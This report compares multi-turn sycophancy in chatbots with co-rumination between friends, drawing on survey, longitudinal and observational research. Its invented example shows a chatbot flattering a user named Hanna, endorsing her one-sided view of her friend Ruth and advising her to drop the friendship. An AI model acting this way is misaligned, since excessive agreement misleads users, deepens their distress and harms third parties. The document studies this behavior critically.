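# Multi-turn sycophancy in language models compared with co-rumination between friends

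## What sycophancy and co-rumination are, and why they are compared

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to agree with, flatter or side with its user more than the evidence warrants. Co-rumination, a term from the psychology of friendship, is when two people talk about problems repeatedly and excessively. Psychologists have linked it both to closer friendship and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Some researchers suspect that a long, agreeable conversation with a chatbot may work similarly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

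An invented exchange shows the behavior. Hanna tells a chatbot that her friend Ruth called off a weekend trip the evening before, blaming work, and that she sent Ruth an angry message. She asks whether she overreacted. The chatbot replies that a late cancellation hurts, that her anger is understandable, and that Ruth may have had a bad week too. Hanna adds that Ruth also cancelled on her in March. The chatbot answers that this would make anyone sore and that twice does begin to look like a pattern, then asks what happened in March. Hanna tells that story and says she now thinks work is just an excuse. The chatbot replies that it does sound as though Hanna puts more into the friendship than Ruth does. When Hanna reports that Ruth still hasn't written back, the chatbot says that going silent is a way of dodging responsibility and that Hanna was right to speak up. In her fifth message, Hanna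 wonders whether to bother with Ruth at all, and the chatbot tells her that she deserves friends who turn up and that stepping back would be healthy.

All five replies are kind, and each goes only slightly further than the one before. But by the end, the chatbot has accepted a motive for Ruth, a verdict on her and a plan to drop her after hearing only one side of the story, and the conversation no longer addresses Hanna's original question. Researchers call each message in a conversation a turn. A single-turn test scores one reply, so it would have covered only the sensible first answer. Detecting the gradual change in the later replies requires a multi-turn test, which covers several exchanges.

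### Sycophancy and its kinds

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe sycophancy as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. What counts as excessive depends on the subject. It is fairly easy to judge in cases of factual sycophancy. If a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees, anyone can look up the correct answer.

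Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "social sycophancy" for when a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image, rather than a claim. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote. In the researchers' example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the user but is also what they hoped to hear, so a test that only counts agreement with stated opinions would miss it.

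Moral sycophancy is taking the user's side on a question of right and wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models for it with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the writer in every post chosen, but the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that other researchers have also used "sycophancy" to mean supporting a user's political views or failing to question how a user frames a request for advice, so a model could do well on one sycophancy test and badly on another.

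Social and moral cases have no factual answer to check against, so Cheng and colleagues compared models' replies with human ones. They found that models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did (Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as 49%). The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and from advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reflect American norms. The comparison is reasonable for a large sample but weaker for any single conversation, where the model may have more or less information than the people who answered. The scores also come from replies to a single post, so they measure agreement at the start of a conversation but not how it changes later. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue for studying sycophancy in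 both individual messages and whole conversations.

Preference training is probably part of the cause. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer has people compare alternative replies to the same message, or has a second model predict which reply people would rate higher. The developer then adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kind of reply more likely. Suppose raters see two answers to Hanna's third message, one saying that she seems to put more into the friendship than Ruth, the other asking whether work might really have been the reason. If raters pick the agreeable answer even slightly more often, training on many thousands of such pairs pushes the model towards agreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did rate sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Raters also judge replies right away, before anyone could know whether Hanna and Ruth made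 up. Sycophancy isn't inevitable, since raters can reward candor too and developers can tell them to. But it can arise without anyone intending it, which may help explain why Cheng and colleagues found it in models from seven different developers.

### Rumination, self-disclosure and co-rumination

Rumination is repetitive, passive thinking about one's own distress and its causes, as when Hanna lies awake replaying the cancelled trip. A person can do it alone. Self-disclosure means telling someone something private. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* (Bastin, Mezulis and colleagues, 2021) describes self-disclosure as a source of closeness between friends that contributes to emotional well-being, and places co-rumination where disclosure and rumination overlap.

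Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the idea in 2002. She defined co-rumination as excessive discussion of personal problems between two people, and gave it five features:

- talking about problems extensively
- rehashing the same problem
- speculating about it, including its causes and its consequences
- encouraging each other to keep talking about it
- dwelling on the bad feelings it brings

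*The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* illustrates co-rumination with friends who keep discussing a girl's fight with her boyfriend, analyzing it from every angle and dwelling on how bad it felt. Rose's questionnaire turns the features of co-rumination into 27 statements about a person's closest friend of the same gender, which respondents rate from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true). One statement is that, when either friend has a problem, the two try to figure out every bad thing that might result.

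Her 2002 survey of 608 schoolchildren linked high co-rumination scores both to closer friendships and to more internalizing symptoms, which are symptoms of depression and anxiety rather than outward problems such as aggression. Researchers call this pairing the trade-off, and it is the main reason people compare chatbots' behavior to co-rumination. People would more easily notice and give up a habit that only made them miserable.

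This report uses "problem talk" for any conversation about a personal problem. Most problem talk is not co-rumination. Friends can offer each other validation, advice, help with coping and the reassurance of not being alone, according to *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*. Problem talk becomes co-rumination when it is excessive and dwells on negative feelings. Rose's definition doesn't specify how many hours or repetitions are excessive, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

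Psychologists also disagree about how harmful co-rumination is. *Reconceptualizing co-rumination* argues that the field has focused too narrowly on the trade-off in teenage friendships, and treats co-rumination as one way people manage emotions together. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found that, in a representative sample of British adults, people who co-ruminated more had less distress in their relationships. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the result can't show which came first.

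*The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* distinguishes co-rumination from venting, where emotional relief matters more than the listener's response, and from verbal rumination, where one person keeps bringing up a problem and the listener does nothing to prolong it. A chatbot fits none of these neatly. It has no troubles of its own to contribute, so the encouragement can't be mutual in the way Rose meant, but the chatbot that asked Hanna what happened in March was plainly prolonging the subject. This difference from co-rumination between friends may be important, because *It takes two to co-ruminate* (2025) found that conversations in which both friends got stuck on a problem had different results from those in which only the person with the problem did.

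### Emotional validation and endorsement

Emotional validation means saying that a person's feelings are understandable, without judging whether their account is right. The chatbot's first reply to Hanna does this by acknowledging that a late cancellation hurts and that her anger makes sense. Both statements would be true even if Ruth had spent the weekend in the office. Reframing means offering another way to interpret the situation. The same reply does a little of this by mentioning that Ruth may have had a bad week.

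Endorsement is agreement with the person's explanation of events or with their moral judgment of others. It begins in the second reply, where the chatbot calls two cancellations a pattern. By the third it has accepted Hanna's theory about how much Ruth cares, and by the fourth it has judged that Ruth is dodging responsibility. These claims about Ruth could be false. The chatbot's tone doesn't change when it starts endorsing them, so someone who reads quickly or is upset may well take all five replies for the same sort of sympathy.

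Published work does not always separate validating a user's feelings from endorsing the user's views. Cheng and colleagues include validation in their definition of sycophancy, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues built their sycophantic chatbot to actively affirm the user's views and reasoning, which is closer to endorsement. *When Support Escalates Distress* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction most carefully, scoring acknowledgment of feelings separately from endorsement of the user's interpretation and from moral alignment with the user. A developer who tried to remove sycophancy by training a model to stop validating feelings would make it colder, and might not change its tendency to accept whatever Hanna says about Ruth.

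### Three meanings of "cumulative"

People who say that sycophancy is cumulative can mean quite different things.

Longer conversations may contain more failures only because they contain more replies. Suppose a model gives an unduly agreeable reply 10% of the time, independently of everything that came before. The chance of at least one such reply in *n* replies is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41% for five replies and 88% for twenty, though the model behaves no worse at the end than at the beginning. A user is still more likely to encounter such a reply in a longer conversation, but this increase does not show whether conversation changes the model's behavior.

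The claim that the rate of failure per turn rises is stronger. For example, the model that gives in 10% of the time at the start might give in 30% of the time by the twentieth reply. To show this, a researcher has to compare late replies with early ones, or give the model the same message with and without the preceding conversation. Concessions can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. Hanna's chatbot concedes something in every reply from the second onward, so the count per reply stays flat, but a concession about a pattern of cancellations is much less serious than advice to leave a friend. In this report, "escalating agreement" means sycophancy that becomes more frequent or more serious as a conversation, or a series of conversations, goes on. UMass Chan Medical School's warning that the safety of chatbot conversations tends to degrade as they get longer is most naturally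 read as a claim of this kind, but counting failures in long chats could not establish it.

The effects on the user can also add up over weeks, even if the model never changes. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every other day for three weeks and wiped the chat history after each conversation, so any cumulative change had to be in the participants. Participants reported feeling more understood as the weeks went by, and the increase was steeper with a sycophantic chatbot than with a neutral one. Their mood after a session and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly.

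### What the comparison predicts

If a sycophantic chatbot works like a co-ruminating friend, five things should follow.

1. Agreement rises over turns. The model should side with the user more often, or on weightier matters, late in a conversation than early on. Friendship research supports this only indirectly, since none of Rose's five features is about agreement. Two friends can pick over a quarrel all night and still differ about who started it.
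2. Closeness rises. Users should come to feel better understood by the chatbot and more attached to it, much as co-ruminating friends report better friendships.
3. Distress rises. Over the same period users should develop more symptoms of depression and anxiety than they otherwise would have.
4. Closeness brings more problem talk. A user who feels understood should return with more problems, which closes the loop. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007), a summary of a study by Rose and two colleagues, reports such a loop among girls, whose improving friendships contributed in turn to more co-rumination.
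5. The harm comes from dwelling and endorsement, and not from disclosure itself. Rose (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Co‐Rumination*, notes that seeking support goes with well-being and that talking becomes a problem when people carry it to a "perseverative extreme", meaning that they cannot let the subject go. Of two users who confide equally much, the one whose chatbot dwells and endorses should therefore fare worse than the one whose chatbot helps to reframe.

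These predictions can fail separately. Among the boys in the 2007 study, co-rumination predicted better friendships but no increase in depression or anxiety, and the same might be true of chatbot users. Sycophancy can also do harm that a study of co-rumination would not measure. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they had been right after dealing with a sycophantic model. Hanna could feel much better after her five messages and still lose a friend. A trial would therefore need to measure symptoms to test the comparison with co-rumination, and judgment to detect the rest of the harm.

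### How far researchers have taken the comparison

Chi and colleagues write that sycophancy in emotional support has "a clinical analog" in co-rumination, which they describe as validation together with a sustained focus on bad experiences and a strengthening of bad feelings. This description gives validation a more central place than Rose's five features do, which makes co-rumination look more like sycophancy than it would on her definition alone. They leave open whether models' replies have this structure, and use their scoring scheme to try to find out. They scored only the model's first reply to each post and left longer conversations for later work, so they could not test the predictions about rising agreement and growing closeness.

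A rival comparison, from psychiatry, is *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can, in extreme cases, come to resemble such a pair. The user expresses beliefs in the conversation, the conversation shapes the chatbot's replies, and the replies confirm the beliefs. This comparison explains rising agreement more naturally than co-rumination does, because it centers on mutual reinforcement of belief. It is less useful for understanding someone like Hanna, who has a grievance and a sympathetic listener but no delusion.

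As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured co-rumination with a chatbot directly. Respondents to the British survey could have named a chatbot, since any confidant was allowed, but the examples its researchers give are a friend, a co-worker, a relative, a romantic partner or some other close person. An obvious first step would be to replace "my friend" with "the chatbot" in Rose's questionnaire. Several of the nine content areas that Bastin and colleagues identify in it would still apply, such as speculating about causes or going over the same problem repeatedly. Others would not, such as how far a person encourages the friend to discuss the friend's own problems, because a chatbot has none. Talking about problems instead of doing other things together would also mean little for a user who opens the program only to talk.

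## Longitudinal studies of friends who co-ruminate

Most of what researchers know about the effects of co-rumination comes from teenagers who answered questionnaires about their friends. Researchers have followed some of them for months or years, which lets them test whether closeness and distress rise together and whether closeness leads to more problem talk.

### What the questionnaire measures

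Rose's Co-Rumination Questionnaire measures a habit rather than any particular conversation. The researcher averages a respondent's 27 ratings into a single score. A score of 4 out of 5 means that a girl rated the statements, on the whole, as mostly true of her and her closest friend. It doesn't show how many hours they talk, or whether the friend would describe the friendship the same way. Many researchers use a nine-statement short form instead. Battaglini, Rnic and colleagues (2024), in *Communication modality matters*, had Canadian adolescents fill it in four times, once each for talking in person, texting, phoning and using social media.

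Children's answers to the questionnaire's different statements are highly consistent with one another. Lind and Gibb (2026), in *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring of Mothers*, report an internal consistency of 0.97 for the full questionnaire, where 1 would mean that the answers were perfectly correlated. Children's scores are less stable over time. Lind and Gibb cite a correlation of 0.54 between scores six months apart, so a fair number of children who co-ruminate a lot do so rather less six months later.

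Because consistency is high, a child who agrees with one statement tends to agree with the rest, so researchers can't tell from the overall score whether any harm comes from the hours of talk, the speculating or the dwelling on bad feelings. A developer who wanted to make a chatbot safer would need to know which of these was responsible.

### The link at a single moment

For her 2002 survey, Rose questioned pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades (roughly ages 8 to 15) once each. She found that co-rumination was linked with both distress and satisfying friendships. Its overlap with ruminating alone accounted for the first link, and its overlap with self-disclosure accounted for the second. If she was right, the distress and the closeness come from different aspects of the same conversations, and friends could in principle keep the closeness without the distress.

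Later surveys have generally found the same link with depression, but it is weak. Spendelow, Simonds and Avery (2017) pooled 38 studies with 12,829 participants and found average correlations of 0.14 to 0.26 between co-rumination and four measures of internalizing problems. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies with 27,794 participants and found a correlation of 0.128 with depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.150).

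An interval that narrow all but rules out an average of zero, but the correlation is still small. Only 1.6% of the variation in symptoms (0.128 squared) goes along with variation in co-rumination. If both scores follow a bell curve and two young people are picked at random, the one who co-ruminates more will also be the more depressed about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

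Dong and colleagues also found a somewhat stronger association in studies that used Rose's original questionnaire than in those that used other versions or had observers code conversations, although the difference was only marginally significant. The original may capture co-rumination better, but some questionnaire items come close to describing unhappiness itself, such as one about talking for a long time about how upset a problem has made the friends. A child who is seldom upset would find it hard to agree with that item.

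Girls report more co-rumination than boys. Spendelow, Simonds and Avery estimated the gap at 0.55 standard deviations, which would put the average girl above about 71% of boys. In Rose's 2002 survey, the gap helped account for both girls' closer friendships and their greater internalizing symptoms. But it may be confined to youth. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* reports no association with gender among British adults and suggests that the tendency evens out over a lifetime.

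Neither of the two meta-analyses found that the correlation between co-rumination and symptoms differed by gender, so co-ruminating more often need not mean suffering more from it. The evidence on friendship is less settled. *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect*, a 2025 study of Chinese adolescents, cites some research that found a stronger link between co-rumination and better friendships among males, and other research that found no such difference.

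### Why researchers measure people twice

Unhappy teenagers have more to talk about, so in a single survey they would score high on both questionnaires even if the talking did nothing to them. To get further, researchers question the same people at least twice and compare teenagers who were equally depressed at the start. In the simplest version they fit an equation:

later symptoms = *a* + *b*₁ × earlier symptoms + *b*₂ × earlier co-rumination + error

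Here *b*₁ measures how far symptoms persist by themselves. The path coefficient of interest, *b*₂, is the difference in later symptoms associated with each extra point of co-rumination among people with the same earlier symptoms. If unhappy teenagers talk more but the talk has no effect, *b*₂ should be close to zero. To test whether distress leads to problem talk, researchers can also predict later co-rumination from earlier symptoms, while controlling for earlier co-rumination.

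Battaglini and colleagues followed 109 adolescents, who were about 13 at the start, for up to two years, with up to six rounds of questionnaires. Their model, which resembles the equation above, fits a line to each person's symptoms over time and estimates whether the line is steeper for people who co-ruminated more at the start. The coefficient for co-rumination by phone was 1.25. If two adolescents co-ruminate equally in person, by text and on social media, but one scores 3 for phone calls and the other scores 2, the first one's depression score should rise by 1.25 points more than the second one's with each unit of time in the model. After four units, the gap between them would have widened by 5 points on a 60-point scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 2.28, so the real coefficient could be almost negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

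In the same model, the coefficient for texting was −1.14, so adolescents who co-ruminated less by text became more depressed. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that texts are too short and slow for prolonged dwelling but still keep friends connected, while phone calls let them go into depth. If so, a typed conversation with a chatbot would be more like a phone call than a text exchange, because the replies are immediate and can run to several paragraphs. The opposite signs for phone and text could also be due to chance, since adolescents who co-ruminate by phone probably do it by text too, and the coefficients of overlapping predictors can easily take opposite signs in a small sample.

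### The trade-off over months and years

Rose, Carlson and Waller published the best-known longitudinal test in 2007. They gave questionnaires to 813 pupils in the same four grades as before, and repeated them six months later. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start showed larger increases in depressive and anxiety symptoms, and their friendships improved more. Girls who started with closer friendships or more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more. Boys who co-ruminated more showed greater improvement in their friendships but no larger increase in symptoms.

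In the girls' results, co-rumination sustains itself because a girl who feels worse has more to discuss, and feeling closer to her friend makes her more willing to discuss it.

*Clarifying Co-Rumination* (Starr and Davila, 2009) found instead that co-rumination did not predict a change in depressive symptoms over the following year among 83 early-adolescent girls. At the start of the study, girls who co-ruminated more did have more depressive symptoms, and they rated their friendships higher for security and communication. The one-year result is limited evidence against Rose because 83 people are too few to detect a small effect reliably. If co-rumination predicted later symptoms as strongly as the pooled correlation of 0.128, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five.

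Other follow-up studies mostly suggest harm, but their results differ. Hankin, Stone and Wright (2010) questioned adolescents over several waves and found that co-rumination predicted rising symptoms and more stress in the adolescents' relationships. Researchers who questioned 1,205 early adolescents in the northeastern United States three times over a year also found that co-rumination predicted increases in internalizing symptoms. Among 437 Dutch youths, it predicted neither anxiety nor depression two months later once researchers controlled for earlier symptoms.

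In *Co-Rumination Predicts the Onset of Depressive Disorders During Adolescence*, Stone, Hankin and colleagues (2011) looked at who developed a clinically significant depressive episode within two years. This is a more serious outcome than a rise of a few points on a symptom scale, which may only reflect a bad month. Adolescents who co-ruminated more became depressed sooner, even after the researchers controlled for their initial symptoms and how much they ruminated alone.

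That second control matters because two other studies found no significant effect of co-rumination independent of solitary rumination. Stone and Gibb (2015), in *Preliminary evidence that co-rumination fosters adolescents' depression risk by increasing rumination*, questioned 201 first-year high school pupils twice, six months apart. Co-rumination predicted an increase in rumination, and rumination predicted an increase in depressive symptoms, but the direct path from co-rumination to symptoms was not significant. Preddy (2010), in *Why Does This Always Happen to Us?*, a master's thesis on young adults, found that co-rumination did not predict depressive symptoms after controlling for rumination.

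These results do not rule out that co-rumination causes harm. Suppose Hanna's long talks with a friend leave her with a dozen new theories about Ruth, and she lies awake going through them. The talks then harm her through brooding, and a researcher who controls for brooding removes that effect from the results. But the results would look the same if Hanna already tended to brood and did so aloud when she had company. Stone and Gibb found that rumination increased after co-rumination, which favors the first explanation, though the finding rests on only two rounds of questionnaires.

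The length of the follow-up may explain some of the disagreement. Battaglini and colleagues note that most of the studies that found harm lasted three to six months, whereas Starr and Davila's lasted a year. Battaglini and colleagues' own study, which lasted up to two years, found no link between talking in person and later symptoms. They suggest that the effect fades because friends co-ruminate about current troubles, which eventually pass. The onset study by Stone and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since it also ran for two years. Perhaps the average effect fades, while a few adolescents become seriously depressed.

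The closeness that accompanies co-rumination may also fade over time. In an earlier diary study, Battaglini and colleagues questioned the same Canadian adolescents twice a day and found that co-ruminating by text or phone went with better mood or greater closeness at the next entry. In the two-year study, those who co-ruminated more in person had better friendships at the start. Friendship quality then declined among adolescents who scored more than about half a point above average for co-rumination, and improved among those who scored more than about half a point below. The researchers suspect that bad news eventually crowds out good news in friendships with a lot of co-rumination.

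If so, the predicted rise in closeness to a chatbot would appear over days or weeks but might not over a year. But friendships that are unusually close when a study begins tend to look more ordinary later, whatever the friends talk about, which could produce the same pattern. Much of the follow-up also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the average participant completed fewer than four of the six rounds.

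### Symptoms that spread between friends

Co-rumination could harm both friends. *Peer Influence during Adolescence* describes a study by Stevens and Prinstein of pupils in grades 6 to 8, in which a best friend's depressive symptoms were associated with the pupil's own symptoms 11 months later. Psychologists call this contagion. In 2012 Schwartz-Mette and Rose surveyed both friends in each pair and found that co-rumination helped to explain how symptoms passed from one to the other.

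Friends can also resemble each other for reasons other than contagion. van der Mey-Baijens, Buil and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence*, note that adolescents with depressive symptoms may seek each other out because they want to be understood. Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking changes in both friends after the friendship has formed, but that requires friendships that last. In the Dutch project that the 2022 study drew on, only 244 of the 497 adolescents took part with the same best friend in all three yearly rounds. A study restricted to lasting pairs leaves out friendships that ended because one friend's problems wore the other out.

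To the extent that co-rumination does harm by exposing each friend to the other's distress, talking to a chatbot should be safer than talking to an unhappy friend, because a chatbot has no depression to pass on. But a friend who starts to feel worse has a reason to change the subject or go home, which a chatbot lacks.

### Who is harmed and who is not

Small average effects like these could come from slight harm to everyone or considerable harm to a few people. Several researchers have looked for a subgroup that is harmed more than the rest.

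Lind and Gibb followed 214 American children, aged 8 to 14 at the start, for two years and assessed them by interview every six months. About half had mothers who had suffered major depression during the child's lifetime, and the rest had mothers with no history of depression. Children of depressed mothers who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms and were more likely to develop major depression, but co-rumination predicted neither outcome in the other children. Lind and Gibb describe this as a "two hit" pattern, in which co-rumination adds to an existing vulnerability.

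The difference in symptoms was present at the first interview and stayed about the same for two years, so co-rumination did not predict any further rise. The finding about major depression is based on 16 children who developed it, 11 of whom had depressed mothers, so a few more or fewer cases in either group could have changed the result.

In *Clarifying co-rumination*, girls' romantic experience interacted with co-rumination to predict changes in their depressive symptoms. Starr and Davila took this to mean that co-rumination may be depressing only under certain circumstances. Its effect may also depend on emotional skills. In *Co-Rumination Moderates the Relation between Emotional Competencies and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, Miller, Borowski and Zeman (2020) followed 101 pairs of friends for two years and found that the link between an adolescent's emotional skills and later depressive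 symptoms depended on the level of co-rumination.

For some adolescents, co-rumination may even be protective. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, surveyed 526 Swedish adolescents three times over 16 months about the best friend they knew only online. Socially anxious adolescents tend to become depressed, but this tendency was weaker in those who co-ruminated more with the online friend. Co-rumination also did no noticeable harm in the sample as a whole. Its correlations with depressive symptoms 8 and 16 months later were 0.09 and 0.06, neither statistically significant.

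Van Zalk and Tillfors reason that a socially anxious teenager often has few friends at school, so an online confidant relieves loneliness even if the conversations are gloomy. This is probably the closest parallel in the friendship research to an isolated person who types their troubles to a chatbot. Without the chatbot, that person may have no one to talk to, rather than a wiser friend. The parallel is limited because these online friends mattered to the adolescents and had to confirm the friendship before joining the study. The school pupils also invited fewer than one online friend for every two pupils in every round.

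The newest evidence distinguishes having people to confide in from co-ruminating with them. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews asked 579 Finnish pupils in grades 4 to 9 to name every classmate with whom they discussed problems or feelings, then to rate four statements about co-rumination for each one. More than half of the pupils named at least two classmates, and 22% named nobody.

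Pupils who named more confidants were more satisfied with their friendships and had slightly fewer internalizing symptoms (a standardized coefficient of −0.12). Those who co-ruminated more intensely with their confidants also had better friendships (0.20), but had more symptoms (0.22). A pupil one standard deviation above average in co-rumination would therefore be expected to score about a fifth of a standard deviation above average in symptoms. The results held when Malamut and Andrews controlled for the number of friends, so the number of confidants was not merely a stand-in for popularity.

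One would expect this pattern if dwelling on problems does harm and disclosing them does not. Malamut and Andrews repeated the survey two to four weeks later and found much the same, although the link between having more confidants and having fewer symptoms reappeared only after they controlled for age and gender. Two surveys so close together can show that a pattern is stable, but they are weak evidence about what causes it. Pupils with few symptoms may find it easier to have several confidants.

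### Whether co-rumination causes the symptoms

Reverse causation also plays a part, as the results for girls in the 2007 study showed. Other researchers who questioned 496 adolescents three times over six months also found that co-rumination and depression each predicted the other. This pattern is compatible with co-rumination doing harm, and is what we would expect if each increased the other. But it means that a large part of any correlation measured at a single time may reflect unhappy people looking for someone to talk to.

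Self-report is another difficulty. Depressed adolescents may remember their conversations as gloomier and longer than they were, which would make their depression and co-rumination scores correlate even if they talked no more than anyone else. Malamut and Andrews raise this possibility, and their data show how much two people's accounts can differ. Among classmates who were named as confidants and also took part in the survey, 37% did not name the other pupil in return. Lind and Gibb avoided some of the problem by having interviewers diagnose depression after speaking to mother and child separately, but they too relied on the child's account of co-rumination.

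Friends' talk and depression might also share causes, such as an anxious temperament or a run of bad luck. Comparing identical twins removes some of these, because twins have the same genes and usually the same home. In 2015, Dirghangi and colleagues used twins to study the influence of friends in early adolescence and concluded that co-rumination fosters anxiety. Lind and Gibb also cite evidence that co-rumination predicts depression even after accounting for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Neither approach can rule out events that affect only one person. If Hanna's parents separate, she will probably talk about it endlessly and feel miserable, but the separation may be making her miserable rather than the talk.

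Controlling for earlier symptoms only partly solves this. Suppose a girl is always gloomier than her classmates and always talks about problems more than they do. One questionnaire measures her usual gloom imperfectly, since she may have filled it in during a good week. Controlling for that answer removes only part of her lasting tendency, and researchers may mistake the rest for an effect of co-rumination. With just two rounds of questionnaires, as in the 2007 study, researchers can't separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person.

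*More benefits than costs* (2026) questioned 510 Dutch adolescents four times, comparing them with one another and with their own averages. Some were about 11 or 12 years old at the start and others were nearly 18. Those who generally co-ruminated more than others showed the familiar trade-off of more depressive symptoms and better friendships. When adolescents co-ruminated more than was usual for them, they also rated their friendship higher than usual, but they were no more depressed than usual. An increase in co-rumination did not predict a later change in symptoms or friendship quality.

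This finding is the most serious challenge to the causal reading of Rose's results. If co-rumination made adolescents depressed, their symptoms should rise during or after periods when they co-ruminated more. The analysis would have missed an effect that came and went between questionnaires, or one confined to a vulnerable minority such as the children of depressed mothers. Even so, the finding makes it likely that much of the link with depression reflects what sort of people co-ruminate. The link with closeness remained in the stricter comparison, at least within the same round of questionnaires.

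Longitudinal surveys cannot settle whether co-rumination causes distress as an experiment could. Researchers can hardly assign teenagers to co-ruminate for years, but they can try to reduce co-rumination. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* describes such a trial, in which groups of Dutch schoolgirls were randomly assigned to the program. Even a successful trial would leave some doubt about the effect of co-rumination, because mindfulness training might relieve distress directly, whether or not it changed how the girls talked to their friends.

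The participants' ages limit how well these estimates apply to people who use chatbots. The studies that Spendelow, Simonds and Avery pooled covered ages 12 to 22, when friends matter a great deal and depression often first appears. Dong and colleagues found a weaker correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults, so figures from schoolchildren may understate the link among older users.

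## Observation and experiments on how problem talk does harm

Questionnaires record how friends remember their conversations. To learn how problem talk might do harm, researchers have also watched friends discuss a problem in the laboratory, measured their stress and, in a few experiments, told them how to talk. Problem talk may do harm because a friend's sympathetic replies reward more of it, because dwelling on bad feelings keeps people from solving the problem, or because talking gives them more to brood about alone. The conversation itself may also be stressful or cause new trouble with other people.

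### Replies that keep the subject going

Rose and her colleagues observed 314 pairs of adolescent friends for *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* (2014). The adolescents first wrote down personal problems to discuss that did not involve the friend. The researchers then examined the conversations statement by statement, looking at how one friend responded when the other said something about a problem, and at what came next.

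Friends who co-ruminated tended to answer each other with engaged replies, such as questions and supportive remarks, which drew out more problem talk. Suppose Hanna tells a friend that Ruth cancelled the trip. Hanna will probably go on to talk about what happened in March if the friend says "Again? What did she say?", but probably not if the friend says "That's a pity" and asks about homework. The conversation can become long without either of them intending it, because each reply only has to make the next complaint a little more likely.

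The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone with a lot left to say may keep talking whatever the reply, and a good listener asks more questions when there is obviously more to hear. Engaged replies also have benefits. Rose, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Girls' and Boys' Problem Talk*, also observed 314 pairs, in two age groups averaging about 13 and 16. They found that engaged replies predicted closer friendships for both girls and boys, though girls spent more time on problems and gave more of these replies. A listener who stopped asking questions might shorten the problem talk, but would probably lose some of the closeness too.

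The 2014 study also examined the five features of co-rumination separately. Talking extensively, rehashing, speculating and encouraging each other to keep talking were all associated with better friendships, while dwelling on bad feelings was associated with internalizing symptoms. If this division is right, two friends could discuss a quarrel at length without harm, as long as they didn't dwell on how bad it felt. But as in the surveys, the symptoms could come first and lead friends to dwell on bad feelings.

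The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. In *Friends' discussions of interpersonal and noninterpersonal problems*, an observational study of 628 adolescents, co-rumination was unrelated to the time friends spent on problems that did not involve other people. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* cites a study by Nicolai, Laney and Mezulis in which co-rumination was associated with depression only when it concerned trouble with other people. This may be because such problems rarely have an answer that would end the discussion. A girl worried about a maths test will get a mark next week, but she and her friend can speculate about a classmate's motives indefinitely.

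### Dwelling on the problem instead of solving it

Dwelling on a problem may do harm by using up the time and attention needed to solve it. Reviewing earlier work in *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) note that people who ruminate find their problems more upsetting and harder to solve. They also cite Waller and colleagues (2014) as evidence that co-rumination prevents problem solving.

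*It takes two to co-ruminate* reports a contrasting result from 85 pairs of college-age friends. Each pair discussed a problem for eight minutes, then each friend watched the recording and rated how much they had been ruminating aloud in every 30-second segment. The researchers plotted each pair's 16 segments on a grid with one friend's rating on each axis. A pair that stayed in the corner where both ratings were high was stuck on the problem together. The more a pair got stuck in this way, the more responsive the friends found each other and the more they considered the problem solved.

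That is the opposite of what one would expect if co-rumination kept friends from finding solutions, though it rests on the friends' own judgment. People can feel they have solved a problem when they have only agreed on an explanation. If Hanna and her friend conclude that Ruth cancelled because she is selfish, the matter will seem settled, although they may be wrong and the friendship with Ruth is no better. Asking the pairs again a week later would help show whether they had solved the problem or only found an explanation that satisfied them.

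*When Chatting About Negative Experiences Helps—and When It Hurts* (Lee et al., 2020) is more informative about the listener's part. In this experiment, participants chatted online about a bad experience. Some received replies that prompted them to relive it by recounting what had happened and how it had felt, while others were prompted to reframe it by taking a broader view. Those who reframed it felt better afterwards and had a greater sense of closure.

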